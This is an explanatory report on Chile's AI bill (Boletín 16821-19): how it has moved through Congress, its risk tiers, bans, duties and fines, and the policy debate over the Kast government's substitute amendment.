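# Chile's risk-based artificial intelligence bill (Boletín 16821-19) and its passage through Congress

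## Where the bill came from and how it has moved through Congress

Chile's artificial intelligence bill is a proposed general law on the development and use of AI systems. Its identifying number in Congress, or boletín, is 16821-19. The bill would sort uses of AI into four classes by risk, ban the riskiest and attach duties to others. Its drafters took this approach largely from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. President Gabriel Boric's government sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 7 May 2024. The Chamber joined it to an earlier bill by some of its members, shortened it, and passed it to the Senate in 2025.

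The bill is not yet law. In early November 2026 a Senate committee agreed unanimously that Chile should legislate on the matter. On 4 December the government of President José Antonio Kast, in office since March, filed an amendment that would replace the whole text. There is no confirmed vote by the full Senate. The bill is separate from Boletín 17795-19, on realistic AI imitations of people, which the Chamber approved in general with 128 votes in July 2026, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

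### How a bill passes in Chile

The President can introduce a bill with an explanatory message (*mensaje*), or legislators can file their own (*moción*), with up to ten signatures in the Chamber. Under the Constitution, only the President can propose measures that touch taxes or the state's finances, create a public body or give an existing one new powers. Deputies can therefore propose rules for AI but not a regulator to enforce them.

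Chambers often merge bills that cover the same ground and debate them as one, and the merged bill keeps all their boletín numbers. For example, a March floor agenda from Chile's Senate (Senado, 2026) lists a single bill on assisted dying and palliative care under four boletín numbers.

A bill's first stage takes place in the chamber where it began, and its second in the other chamber. In each stage, a specialist committee studies the text and reports to the floor, and the Finance committee also examines anything that costs public money. Members vote first on approval in general, which settles only whether there should be a law on the subject, known in Chile as the "idea of legislating". They vote later on approval in particular, going article by article and considering the amendments. Committees also vote in both rounds, but their votes are only recommendations to the floor.

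Legislators and the President can both propose amendments. A substitute amendment replaces a bill's entire text, but the bill keeps its number and its place in the procedure, so a new government that dislikes its predecessor's bill can rewrite it without starting over. But the Constitution requires any amendment to bear directly on the bill's central ideas.

If the second chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the first for a third stage, in which members vote only on the changes. For example, the Senate's March agenda included a reform of the political system that had returned with the deputies' amendments. If the first chamber rejects the changes, a mixed committee with equal numbers of deputies and senators looks for a compromise, and both chambers vote on its proposal. If that also fails, the President can ask the first chamber to reconsider the second chamber's version. A two-thirds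 vote against that version in the first chamber defeats either the disputed part or the whole bill.

The President also controls the pace, at least formally, by attaching an urgency to a bill. The three grades, "simple", "suma" and "discusión inmediata", give a chamber 30, 15 and 6 days to act, respectively. All three are in common use. The March agenda includes bills under the fastest grade, and an agenda the Senado (2026) issued in September includes bills under the two slower ones.

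### From a national policy to two bills

Chile's Senate was working on AI before the bill was drafted. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critical study of the bill from the Universidad Católica, traces this work to 2019, when the Senate's committee on future challenges, science and technology asked a group of experts for a strategic plan. That year Chile also adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation, and several ministries assessed the need for a national policy. After two public consultations, the science ministry launched the first National Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2021, which guides the government's own work but does not bind companies.

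A push towards legislation came from UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture. Chile was the first country to carry out UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which assesses how prepared member states are to apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. In the message that opens the 2024 bill, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2024), which handles the government's business with Congress, reported that more than 300 people took part, in seven discussion groups. It said the results led the science ministry to begin updating the national AI policy in 2023 and also showed a need for new regulation. This is the government's own account, written to win votes, but the updated policy of 2024 is consistent with it, since the section on governance and ethics sets the aim of building a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI systems.

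In 2023 the same Senate committee convened a second, larger panel, with more than 120 specialists by Amunátegui and colleagues' count. Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, described it in a July 2024 presentation as five working groups with more than 100 members (Etcheverry 2024). The panel agreed that Chile should regulate the basic principles of AI to protect rights already in Chilean law. It also wanted to avoid overregulation, keep new rules consistent with existing ones and leave room for a domestic industry.

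Eight deputies had already filed Boletín 15869-19, a bill to regulate "artificial intelligence systems, robotics and related technologies", on 24 April 2023. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robotica* (2023), a briefing note from the Universidad Católica's medical school, lists the signatories as Eric Aedo, Tomás Lagomarsino, Karen Medina, Cosme Mellado, Erika Olivera, Rubén Darío Oyarzo, Marisela Santibáñez and Nelson Venegas. Two were independents, and the others came from the Christian Democrats, the Radicals, the Socialists, the Communists and the Partido de la Gente, a populist party outside the traditional blocs. Two days later the bill went to the Chamber's committee on the future, science, technology, knowledge and innovation (the Future committee). In July it was not yet on the committee's upcoming agendas, but by October the committee was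 hearing witnesses on it.

The executive introduced its bill on 7 May 2024 with the backing of 11 ministries. It had 32 permanent articles in ten titles, plus four transitional provisions. Etcheverry presented it as the product of the deputies' hearings and the Senate's panel. The government may have had another reason to write its own bill when one was already before the Chamber. The 2024 text gave enforcement to a data protection agency, which the eight deputies behind that earlier bill could not have proposed under the rules on who may initiate legislation.

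### The first stage: the Chamber of Deputies

On 8 May, the day after the bill arrived, the Chamber sent it to the Supreme Court, because the Constitution requires Congress to consult the court before changing the organisation or powers of the judiciary. Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024) contains the court's reply, dated 21 June. The Chamber merged the executive's bill with the members' bill, which was still before the Future committee. The merged text reached the Senate under the members' bill's longer title, which also mentions robotics and related technologies.

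The two main accounts of the hearings differ on how many people the committee heard. Etcheverry said it heard about 100 experts over eight months on the members' bill alone. Amunátegui and colleagues count more than 35 "actors" in 2023 and 2024, and attribute them to the executive's bill. Since that bill did not exist in 2023, their count must include at least some hearings on the members' bill, so adding the two figures would double-count some hearings. The figures may also measure different things, because an "actor" can be a company or a public body that sends several people. "More than 35" is a minimum, while Etcheverry's figure is a round number from a minister with an interest in showing wide consultation. It is safer to say that the committee heard at least 35 organisations and individuals across the two bills, and perhaps as many as 100 experts.

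Acuna (2023), an academic from the informatics department of the Universidad de Santiago, told the committee in October 2023 that the members' bill would provide a useful framework for developing, selling and using AI systems, then set out objections to its second article. Those who made submissions in 2024 included Amazon, the Consejo para la Transparencia (the state body that oversees access to public information) and Carlos Amunátegui, a law professor and the first author of the Universidad Católica study. The study uses his submission as part of its evidence, so it is partly the work of a participant in the debate. According to the study, the hearings exposed several shortcomings in the bill, including very broad risk categories and overlaps with existing law.

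The government submitted amendments to its own bill on five occasions. The Future committee approved the bill in May 2025. CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a set of slides published that June by the Santiago chamber of commerce, lists the remaining steps as the Finance committee, a floor debate and vote, and then the Senate. The Chamber of Deputies completed its part between June and December 2025. By December the Senate had a text of six titles, 18 permanent articles and one transitional provision.

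That is a little over half of the original articles. Criticism of the bill made in 2024, especially in the hearing testimony, may therefore concern provisions that never reached the Senate.

### The second stage: a new government and a long wait

When Kast took office in March 2026, the bill was already in the Senate, and the new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, wanted a different kind of law. It was unclear at first what form the change would take. In mid-August, Arriaza (2026), in *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030*, reported that the ministry was preparing a new AI bill, which would have had to start again at the first stage. By 30 August, the government was planning a substitute amendment to the existing bill instead, and T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that it would file the amendment within days.

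The amendment took more than three months to prepare. On 5 September, Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) described it as still in preparation. A month later, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) also described it as unfinished and said the amendment would drop the risk categories.

Part of the delay seems to have come from inside the government. On 4 November, Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the finance ministry, the President's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft. The fiscal dispute was over accelerated depreciation of 100%, a tax benefit that would let technology firms write off the full cost of an investment at once. Eight days later, T13's *Diferencias de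 Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported that finance minister Jorge Quiroz's team had rejected the benefit.

The Senate committee that had convened the expert panels of 2019 and 2023 voted on the bill in early November, before the ministries had agreed. Rojo Edwards now chaired the committee, and its other members were Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, the senators had waited for the government's amendment and held the vote when it did not arrive. They unanimously approved the bill in general, which made it ready for the floor. They also set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments and expected the science ministry to submit its text by then.

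The committee's unanimous vote does not necessarily show support for the Chamber's text. A yes vote in general means only that a senator thinks Chile should have a law on AI, and the committee knew when it voted that the government intended to replace every article. Senators could therefore vote yes whether they favoured the risk-based model or wanted to drop it.

The government met the deadline on its last day. Olmos and Rivera (2026) report in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* that the substitute amendment entered Congress on Friday 4 December. The amendment proposes a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, and it leaves the disputed tax incentives for later debate.

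That filing is the last confirmed step, and the committee's vote in early November is the last confirmed vote. The Senate normally opens the period for amendments after the floor has approved a bill in general, so the floor may have voted in November, but this is unconfirmed. The senators still have to vote article by article, and they can adopt the government's text, keep the Chamber's or combine the two. If they change the Chamber's text, the bill returns to the Chamber of Deputies for a third stage. Chileans elected a new Chamber in November 2025, so many of the deputies voting on those changes would have had no part in passing the original version.

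## What the bill bans, what it requires and who would enforce it

The government filed one version of the bill (the 2024 text), and the Chamber sent a shorter one to the Senate (the Chamber's text). The 2024 text describes the scheme in more detail.

### Who and what the 2024 text covers

*Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The government took this definition from the OECD's 2023 update and wanted it broad enough to outlast changes in the technology. It covers both chatbots and models that score loan applications.

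The main duties fall on providers and implementers, either of which can be a person, a firm or a state body. A provider develops an AI system to market it or put it into service, whether free or for payment. An implementer, which EU law calls a deployer, uses an AI system for non-private purposes. The bill calls both groups "operators", along with importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The law would apply to anyone who markets a system in Chile and to implementers domiciled there. It would also apply to providers and implementers abroad if people in Chile use the system's output.

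There are three exemptions:

- **Defence.** The law would not cover systems developed and used for national defence. The defence ministry would list them in a classified resolution, so the public would not know which systems were exempt.
- **Research before marketing.** Research, testing and development are exempt if they respect fundamental rights, but tests in real-world conditions are not.
- **Open-source components.** These are exempt unless a provider markets them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. The EU AI Act also withdraws its open-source exemption from banned systems. The Chilean clause mentions only high-risk ones, so on a literal reading a component of a banned system would stay exempt, although the system itself would be illegal.

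All operators must observe eight principles, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and consumer protection. These apply even to systems in the lowest tier, "no evident risk", for which the bill sets no other specific duties. But the article on infringements sets no fine for breaching a principle.

### The seven bans

Article 6 of the 2024 text lists the systems whose risk is unacceptable.

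| Banned system | Exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulation by imperceptible techniques that leads people to act in ways that damage their physical or mental health | Therapy, with specific and express informed consent and any health permit required |
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age, poverty or mental capacity to alter behaviour substantially or limit a person's will, causing actual or potential harm; also systems that harm people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, especially children's | None |
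| Biometric categorisation based on sensitive personal data that leads to detrimental or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment | Therapy, on the same conditions |
| Generic social scoring based on social behaviour, socioeconomic level or personal characteristics that leads to detrimental or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment | None |
| Real-time remote biometric identification from video in publicly accessible spaces | Public security and prosecution bodies, to prevent, investigate or punish crimes or carry out sentences |
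| Facial recognition databases built by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or closed-circuit television | None |
| Inference of emotions in criminal law enforcement, criminal procedure, border management, workplaces and schools | None |

Several of these bans differ in effect from the EU's. The EU Act lets police use real-time facial recognition only for a short list of serious purposes, and normally requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use first. The Chilean exception, one of the bill's main points of dispute, covers crimes in general and does not itself require prior approval.

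Chile's ban on emotion recognition is stricter than the EU's. The EU prohibits it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats most other uses as high-risk. The bill's 2024 text also bans it in policing and at borders, with no exceptions. But the text has no equivalent of the EU's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality.

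The social scoring ban could cover more than its title suggests. The EU ban applies only if a score draws on behaviour or characteristics observed over time and the resulting treatment is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. The Chilean wording covers any system that classifies people by personal characteristics with a result that is detrimental to them. Many ordinary tools do this, including ones that rank borrowers or job applicants. The word "generic" in the ban's title points to a narrower reading, but the bill does not define it.

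### What makes a system high-risk

Under article 7, a system is high-risk if it poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumer rights. Whether a risk is significant depends on its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and on its capacity to affect one or more people.

A system that met this test would probably not be subject to the duties unless it also appeared on a government list. Article 30 requires the science ministry to issue a regulation listing the high-risk and limited-risk systems to which the rules apply. Chile's Congress would therefore vote on the test but leave the list to the government, whereas European legislators voted on the EU Act's main list of high-risk uses because it is part of the law itself.

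A Technical Advisory Council would propose the list and update it at least every two years. The science minister or a delegate would chair the council, which would have 15 other members. Public bodies, such as the ministries of defence and economy and the national cybersecurity agency, would choose eight of them. The minister would appoint the other seven for two years: three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. The members would be unpaid, and their proposals would not bind the minister.

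The law could take effect before the ministry issues the regulation. It would come into force on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the ministry would have 12 months from publication to issue the regulation. If the law were published in December, it would be in force within weeks, while the list might not exist until the following December.

### The duties on high-risk systems

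Article 8 sets seven requirements for high-risk systems:

- **Risk management.** Operators must assess risks continuously throughout the system's life, with regular reviews, and plan for failures. They can build this into risk procedures they already have.
- **Data governance.** Systems trained on data need controls suited to their purpose and context, as far as this is technically possible.
- **Technical documentation.** This must be intelligible and demonstrate that the system complies with the law.
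- **Logging.** The system must be able to record information and security events while it runs.
- **Transparency.** Operators and the people on the receiving end must reasonably be able to understand how the system works, and operators must be able to interpret its output.
- **Human oversight.** Technically trained people must be able to supervise the system, in proportion to its risks. The aim is to limit harm from both its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.
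- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** Developers must design for security from the start, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life.

The regulation would fill in the details and could set different standards for smaller firms.

Article 9 obliges the operator to immediately deactivate, withdraw or recall any system on the market that does not meet these requirements. Article 10 requires implementers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and document the results. This reverses the EU's arrangement, in which the provider runs the main monitoring system and the deployer supplies information to it. A Chilean hospital or employer that bought a high-risk tool would have to set up its own monitoring.

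Article 8 also sets requirements for "systems" without dividing them between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it, whereas the EU Act gives each its own list of duties. The committee's version of the bill may have improved on this, since the CCS slides of June 2025 describe duties that depend on each operator's involvement in the system and control over it.

The 2024 text does not require official approval before a high-risk system goes on sale. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the science ministry stressed in 2025 that the later version does not require it either. In the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before marketing a high-risk system, but for many systems, including those used in hiring, it can carry out the assessment itself.

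### Limited risk, incidents and sandboxes

Limited-risk systems pose a non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error when they interact with people. Their providers and implementers must try to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The bill uses the verb *procurar* (to endeavour), so this duty is weaker than the EU's obligation to ensure that people are informed. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes are exempt, unless the public can use them to report offences.

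The 2024 text defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that causes, or could cause, death, serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or damage to people, property or the environment. Anyone may report an incident to the Personal Data Protection Agency (the Agency), but nobody is required to. The Agency then informs the operator of the report. The operator must notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident and take corrective measures. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, so regulators there do not have to rely on victims or whistleblowers.

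The bill also provides for sandboxes, which are time-limited trials of new AI systems under a public body's supervision before the systems reach the market. The public body and the company would agree on a plan, and the body could suspend the trial if the company cannot reduce a significant risk. A company that follows the plan and the body's guidance in good faith would be exempt from fines but would remain liable for any harm to third parties. Smaller firms would get training and, if the budget allows, priority access. Public bodies could choose whether to set up sandboxes, whereas every EU member state must have at least one.

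### The Agency's powers and the fines

The 2024 text gives enforcement to the Agency, which Congress was then creating through a separate bill and which Law 21.719 has since legally established. The government chose the Agency on the grounds that AI systems depend on data. The Agency could demand information from any operator, summon managers, advisers and employees to testify, rule on complaints and impose fines. Its listed powers do not expressly include ordering a system off the market, which EU authorities can do.

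The Agency could open a case on its own initiative or in response to a complaint. The operator would have 15 working days to answer the charges, and the procedure could last no more than six months. An operator could challenge the decision in a court of appeals and then in the Supreme Court.

There are three classes of infringement. Chilean law sets fines in UTM, an inflation-indexed unit. The conversions below use unofficial rates of 72,151 pesos to the UTM and 985.14 pesos to the dollar, as shown on the news site BioBioChile's page *La inteligencia artificial no espera a Chile* (2026), dated 28 October 2026.

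| Class | Infringement | Maximum fine | In pesos | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Breaking the disclosure rules for limited-risk systems | 5,000 UTM | 361 million | 366,000 |
| Serious | Breaking the article 8 rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 UTM | 722 million | 732,000 |
| Very serious | Putting a banned system into service or using it | 20,000 UTM | 1.44 billion | 1.46 million |

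In setting a fine, the Agency would consider how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected, the operator's sales, and the operator's efforts to repair the damage and cooperate. The fine could not exceed the cap, however high the sales. The Chilean maximum is about €1.3 million, which would matter to a local start-up but hardly to a multinational. In the EU, the maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms.

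The list of infringements also omits an operator's failure to withdraw a non-compliant system, monitor it after sale or notify the victims of an incident. The Agency could still fine the operator for the underlying breach of article 8, if there was one. People who suffer harm could also sue for compensation and ask a court to stop the harmful activity.

### What the Chamber changed

The permanent articles in the 2024 text are numbered 1 to 31, although Amunátegui and colleagues count 32. The Chamber cut the total to 18, and five of the articles it removed set up the Technical Advisory Council. It probably removed those five late in the first stage, since the slides from after the committee's vote still include a ministerial advisory council.

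It is less certain who would enforce the Chamber's text. *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, an article from the digital policy project CADE, reports that the text no longer includes the council or "a dedicated enforcement authority". But CNN Chile, summarising the Senate's explanation of the bill in November 2026, describes a body that would supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems.

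The two accounts may be compatible. The 2024 text never proposed a dedicated AI authority, only new powers for a data protection agency, so the lack of such an authority does not mean that the Agency lost its role. Amunátegui and colleagues discuss criticism of the Agency and the council in the same sentence, and note that the Chamber removed the council but not that it removed the Agency. The Agency is therefore the most likely enforcer, but this is unconfirmed.

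It is also unclear who would classify systems. Article 6 of the Chamber's text, which Amunátegui and colleagues reproduce, defines the same four tiers. Without the council, however, no expert body would propose which systems belong in them. The science ministry might still issue a list by regulation. If it did not, operators would have to apply the definitions themselves and risk a fine if the enforcer later disagreed.

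The definition of a high-risk use also changed. It now covers uses that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, and no longer lists health, safety, the environment and consumer rights separately. Chile's Constitution already protects life, physical integrity, health and a clean environment, so the change may matter most for consumers, whose rights come mainly from ordinary law.

The Chamber's text classifies "uses" of AI rather than systems, in line with the government's claim that it is regulating how people use the technology and not the technology itself. But the text defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system, as well as any activity by an operator, so a developer could be engaged in a "use" before it has any customers.

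The definition of an incident now covers only harm that occurs, whereas the 2024 text also included harm that might have occurred. A near miss, such as a doctor catching a medical system's dangerous recommendation in time, would therefore probably no longer count. The new definition also adds infringement of copyright and related rights.

According to CADE, the Chamber also added a duty for operators of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to label the material or disclose that AI has altered it. The deputies expanded the mandate of the Consejo para la Transparencia. A new clause commits the state to promoting AI and the infrastructure it needs, though Amunátegui and colleagues object that no other article explains how it would do so.

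According to CNN Chile, the bill still bans social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with exceptions, real-time biometric recognition in public spaces. The outlet also reports stricter obligations for AI in education, employment, health and public order, and an unchanged maximum fine of 20,000 UTM. High-risk systems therefore still have some duties, but it is unconfirmed whether all seven from article 8 remain. The bill also keeps the sandboxes.

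### General-purpose models

Neither version appears to have separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The EU Act's chapter on these models requires developers to document them and sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations.

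In the 2024 text, a company that offers such a model to the public as a finished chatbot is a provider like any other. A company that only supplies the model for others to build on may instead be a "technology provider", a category that covers suppliers of pre-trained models and software components. Technology providers are not among the operators who bear the main duties, and their only specific task is to help an operator deactivate or withdraw a non-compliant high-risk system. A Chilean firm that built a high-risk product on a foreign model could therefore be responsible for documenting and explaining the system even though it did not make the underlying model and could not inspect it.

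The Chamber's text appears to have no specific rules for foundation models, though the evidence is indirect. Amunátegui and colleagues describe the EU's rules on these models in detail but mention no Chilean equivalent, and they criticise the bill for ignoring how the models work.

### Three tools under the two texts

If a retailer in Santiago used a Spanish company's tool to rank job applicants by their CVs, the 2024 text would treat the retailer as an implementer and the Spanish company as a provider. It would cover both because the rankings are used in Chile. The tool could well count as high-risk, since Chile's Constitution forbids job discrimination that is not based on ability or suitability. The duties would apply only once the ministry had listed hiring tools. The Spanish company would then need to document the tool and make it possible to supervise, and the retailer would need to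 monitor it. The EU's Act already lists hiring tools. There is also a small chance that the ranking would count as banned social scoring, because it classifies people by personal characteristics and those ranked low miss out on a job.

Under the Chamber's text, the tool would probably still be high-risk, since CNN Chile's summary lists employment among the high-risk areas. It is less clear whether the law would cover the Spanish company, because the summary mentions only national operators and foreign ones domiciled in Chile. If the summary is accurate, the Chamber dropped the rule about output used in Chile, and the law might not cover a company that sold the tool online from Madrid, even though it would cover the Chilean customer.

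If the company adds video interviews and software that infers applicants' emotions from their faces, both companies could face the highest fine, because the 2024 text bans emotion inference "in workplaces". They might argue that an applicant at home is not in a workplace. The European Commission's guidelines on the equivalent EU ban treat recruitment as part of the workplace, but the Chilean text does not specify whether recruitment counts.

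The Chamber's text may have dropped the ban. Amunátegui and colleagues note that the text defines an "emotion recognition system" in article 3 but never uses the term again. This suggests that the ban was removed but does not prove it, because the 2024 ban did not use that term either and referred instead to systems that evaluate "emotional states". If the ban has gone, the retailer could use the tool as long as it met the high-risk rules.

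Finally, the retailer puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries, a typical limited-risk system. Under the 2024 text, once the regulation listed such chatbots, the retailer and the provider would have to try to make clear that customers were talking to a machine, or face a fine of up to 5,000 UTM. The Chamber's text defines limited risk almost the same way, but its new labelling rule also covers synthetic text, so the retailer might have to mark the chatbot's answers as AI-generated too.

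## Whether Chile should have one general AI law based on risk

The main participants in the Chilean debate all accept some rules for AI and disagree mostly about which laws should contain them. The Boric government wanted a single law that classified AI uses by risk. Researchers at the Universidad Católica would rather amend the laws that already govern areas such as banking and health. The Kast government also wants a general law, but would leave penalties to other legislation.

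Chile already deals with some uses of AI piecemeal. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the consumer protection service has issued guidance on AI, the public procurement agency has written standard tender terms for AI projects, and the financial regulator has consulted on rules for investment advice and algorithmic trading. A briefing for members of Congress, *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), found that the state governs its own use of AI mainly through official letters, codes of ethics and recommendations.

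### The case for a single law

Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister who presented the 2024 text, argued that the rules should be proportionate to the risk. In a launch statement published by Semanario Local, she contrasted an algorithm meant to influence people's emotions with one that recommends music. The statement put a tool that filters job applications in the high-risk tier and a tool that suggests films or songs in the lowest tier.

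Etcheverry also argued that the law would be manageable for companies, because they would classify their own systems against an official list and would not need certification before going to market. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), another version of the launch statement, emphasises the sandboxes and the help for smaller firms. A company that knew its tier would know its duties, but this certainty depends on the list, and the Chamber has since removed the council that would have proposed it.

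By 2025 the science ministry had four reasons for regulating now: the growing use of AI in critical sectors, the risks to fundamental rights, the need for rules that give people the confidence to innovate, and alignment with international standards. The slides *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* also list these reasons, and add that a few companies and countries control the cloud services, chips and foundation models on which Chile depends. That is a reason to build local capacity, but risk tiers would do little to reduce the dependence.

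Etcheverry's argument that the bill would fit well with the rules of Chile's technology trading partners is only partly convincing. It is true of the EU, and a Chilean company that sells a high-risk system there will have to meet the EU's rules anyway. But much of the AI that Chileans use comes from the United States, which has no equivalent federal law. For a company that sells only in Chile, European-style duties would add costs without helping it export.

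A better argument for a binding law is that organisations can ignore voluntary principles. Álvarez and Mena, cited by Amunátegui and colleagues, warned in 2024 that a framework of ethical principles might remain a declaration with no practical effect. A public body that disregards a recommendation on AI does not necessarily break the law. A general law would also give people the same basic protection whether an algorithm was used to refuse them a job, a loan or a state benefit, and they would not have to wait for each regulator to act.

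### The Universidad Católica's alternative

Amunátegui and colleagues oppose a general law because AI is a general-purpose technology. They compare such a law to a "framework law of electricity" or a "framework law of mathematics". In their view, AI's risks come entirely from the context in which people use it. A customer service chatbot raises questions of consumer law, while a surgical tool raises questions of medical liability. Banks, hospitals and transport companies already have their own rules and regulators, so another layer would add costs and create disputes over which regulator is in charge.

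They would therefore amend existing laws to fill gaps, starting with those on consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. Specialist regulators would then supervise algorithms as part of their normal work.

The authors would be stricter with the state, which is harder to hold responsible than a company. Before a public body used AI to allocate benefits, for example, it would have to register the system and obtain an audit report showing that the system had been tested and met minimum technical standards. Anyone could request the report under transparency rules, and the people affected would have a right to an explanation of the decision that they could understand.

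The second half of the proposal would remove the risk tiers and the fines attached to them, and set minimum standards for how developers build and train models. These would include duties to provide information, keep reasonable records and test in proportion to the foreseeable harm. The level of care required would depend on whether someone was a developer, supplier, integrator or user.

Companies could also qualify for a "safe harbour". If they had certified compliance with an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the law would presume that they had taken due care. Courts would decide on compensation if a system still caused harm.

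This plan is closer to general legislation than the electricity comparison suggests, because its standards for building AI would apply in every sector. It also has practical problems. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and the NIST framework is voluntary guidance with no official certificate. A company could therefore earn the presumption of due care without anyone having tested the model that caused the harm. Many models that Chileans use are also trained abroad, where Chilean authorities would struggle to check the training.

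The authors themselves describe another weakness of relying on courts. Digital technologies often cause many people small losses that are hard to price and rarely worth a lawsuit. A regulator can act on such cases without waiting for a victim to sue. Collective consumer claims could cover some of these cases, but only where the victims are consumers.

Both sides claim support from the Senate's work in 2023. Etcheverry presented the bill as partly a product of that work, but Amunátegui and colleagues say the Senate committee concluded that Chile was not ready for a framework law and should first find out which existing rules AI had made inadequate. The experts convened by the committee also discussed regulating the harm AI causes instead of classifying AI by risk. A law could set out the basic principles they agreed on without using risk tiers.

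### The Kast government's replacement text

T13 reported that science minister Ximena Lincolao called the Boric bill "incongruous" and objected to its basis in European legislation centred on prevention and prohibitions. The government instead looked to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment and innovation. In October, Cooperativa quoted Lincolao as wanting to enable "development, creation, testing and experimentation" at every level, rather than have the country only observe.

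Lincolao called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma in an interview with Gómez (2026), *Ximena Lincolao*. She said the conversation could not have a tone of fear, "because fear paralyses". She also accepted that AI would increase unemployment, and is counting on training to help.

The government's substitute amendment follows this approach. It requires no prior authorisation, focuses strongly on the state, and leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws, according to Olmos and Rivera. Lincolao said the amendment "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

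The 2024 text did not require prior authorisation either, so the larger difference is in the penalties. Under the Boric bill, a company could be fined for failing to document a high-risk system even if the system had harmed nobody, whereas the amendment would leave any penalty to other laws.

For example, if a hiring tool discriminated against women, labour and anti-discrimination law would still apply. But a rejected applicant would need evidence of how the tool worked, and the employer might not have kept any unless another rule required it. Amunátegui and colleagues recognise this problem and say that if Chile wants a general law, it should focus on creating evidence that a court can later weigh. The senators could therefore keep record-keeping duties even if they drop the risk tiers, though it is unconfirmed whether the government's text includes any.

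Like the Universidad Católica's plan, the amendment leaves sanctions to sectoral law, but it is still a framework law, which the university's authors oppose. Their plan also depends on Congress amending the sectoral laws. If Congress passed the framework without amending them, some harmful uses could have no specific rule or penalty.

Experts had raised a similar concern before the government filed its text. In September, Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* their warning that the challenge would be to reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. In the opinion column *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) argued that the real question was which governance model would let Chile both protect people and develop its own AI capabilities.

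The amendment could also face a procedural challenge. Hermosilla and Jara (2022), in *Las indicaciones legislativas en el proceso de formación de la ley*, describe two earlier cases in which the executive tried to replace a whole bill during its second stage, one on private health insurance and the other on the Water Code. Both attempts led to disputes over their constitutionality that delayed work on the bills.

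### What other countries do

Japan is the clearest example of a general AI law without risk tiers. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the government began with broad principles based on dignity, diversity and sustainability, then reviewed its legal institutions to find where AI might require reform. Japan relied on non-binding guidelines until 2025, when it passed a law to promote the research, development and use of AI.

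The Japanese law assigns responsibilities for governing AI and sets basic principles, including transparency, but requires no predetermined risk assessments. Most of its provisions prepare for later laws and policies. It gives some responsibilities to companies that develop, supply or use AI, but sets no fines for failing to meet them. Amunátegui and colleagues consider it favourable to development but think it still needs to go further on critical issues.

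Japan shows that a country can have a general AI law without risk tiers. But its law is a less useful model for anyone who wants enforceable rights, because much depends on guidelines and on laws that may come later. Chile would also have to do a legal review first, as Japan did.

Singapore has no law that regulates AI directly. It relies on rules for financial services and personal data, plus a testing framework that imposes no specific obligations on developers or users. In January 2024 its government added a framework for generative AI, which covers problems such as false outputs and conflicts with human values.

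The United States is harder to copy because it does not have a single approach. Amunátegui and colleagues describe the national model as self-regulation, but they also mention a 2025 California law on large AI developers, which they say will apply to more than half of the world's most important AI companies. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* that a Chilean delegation led by Lincolao visited Washington in September to learn about standards and governance. Following the United States could mean letting companies regulate themselves or setting binding rules for the few that build the largest models.

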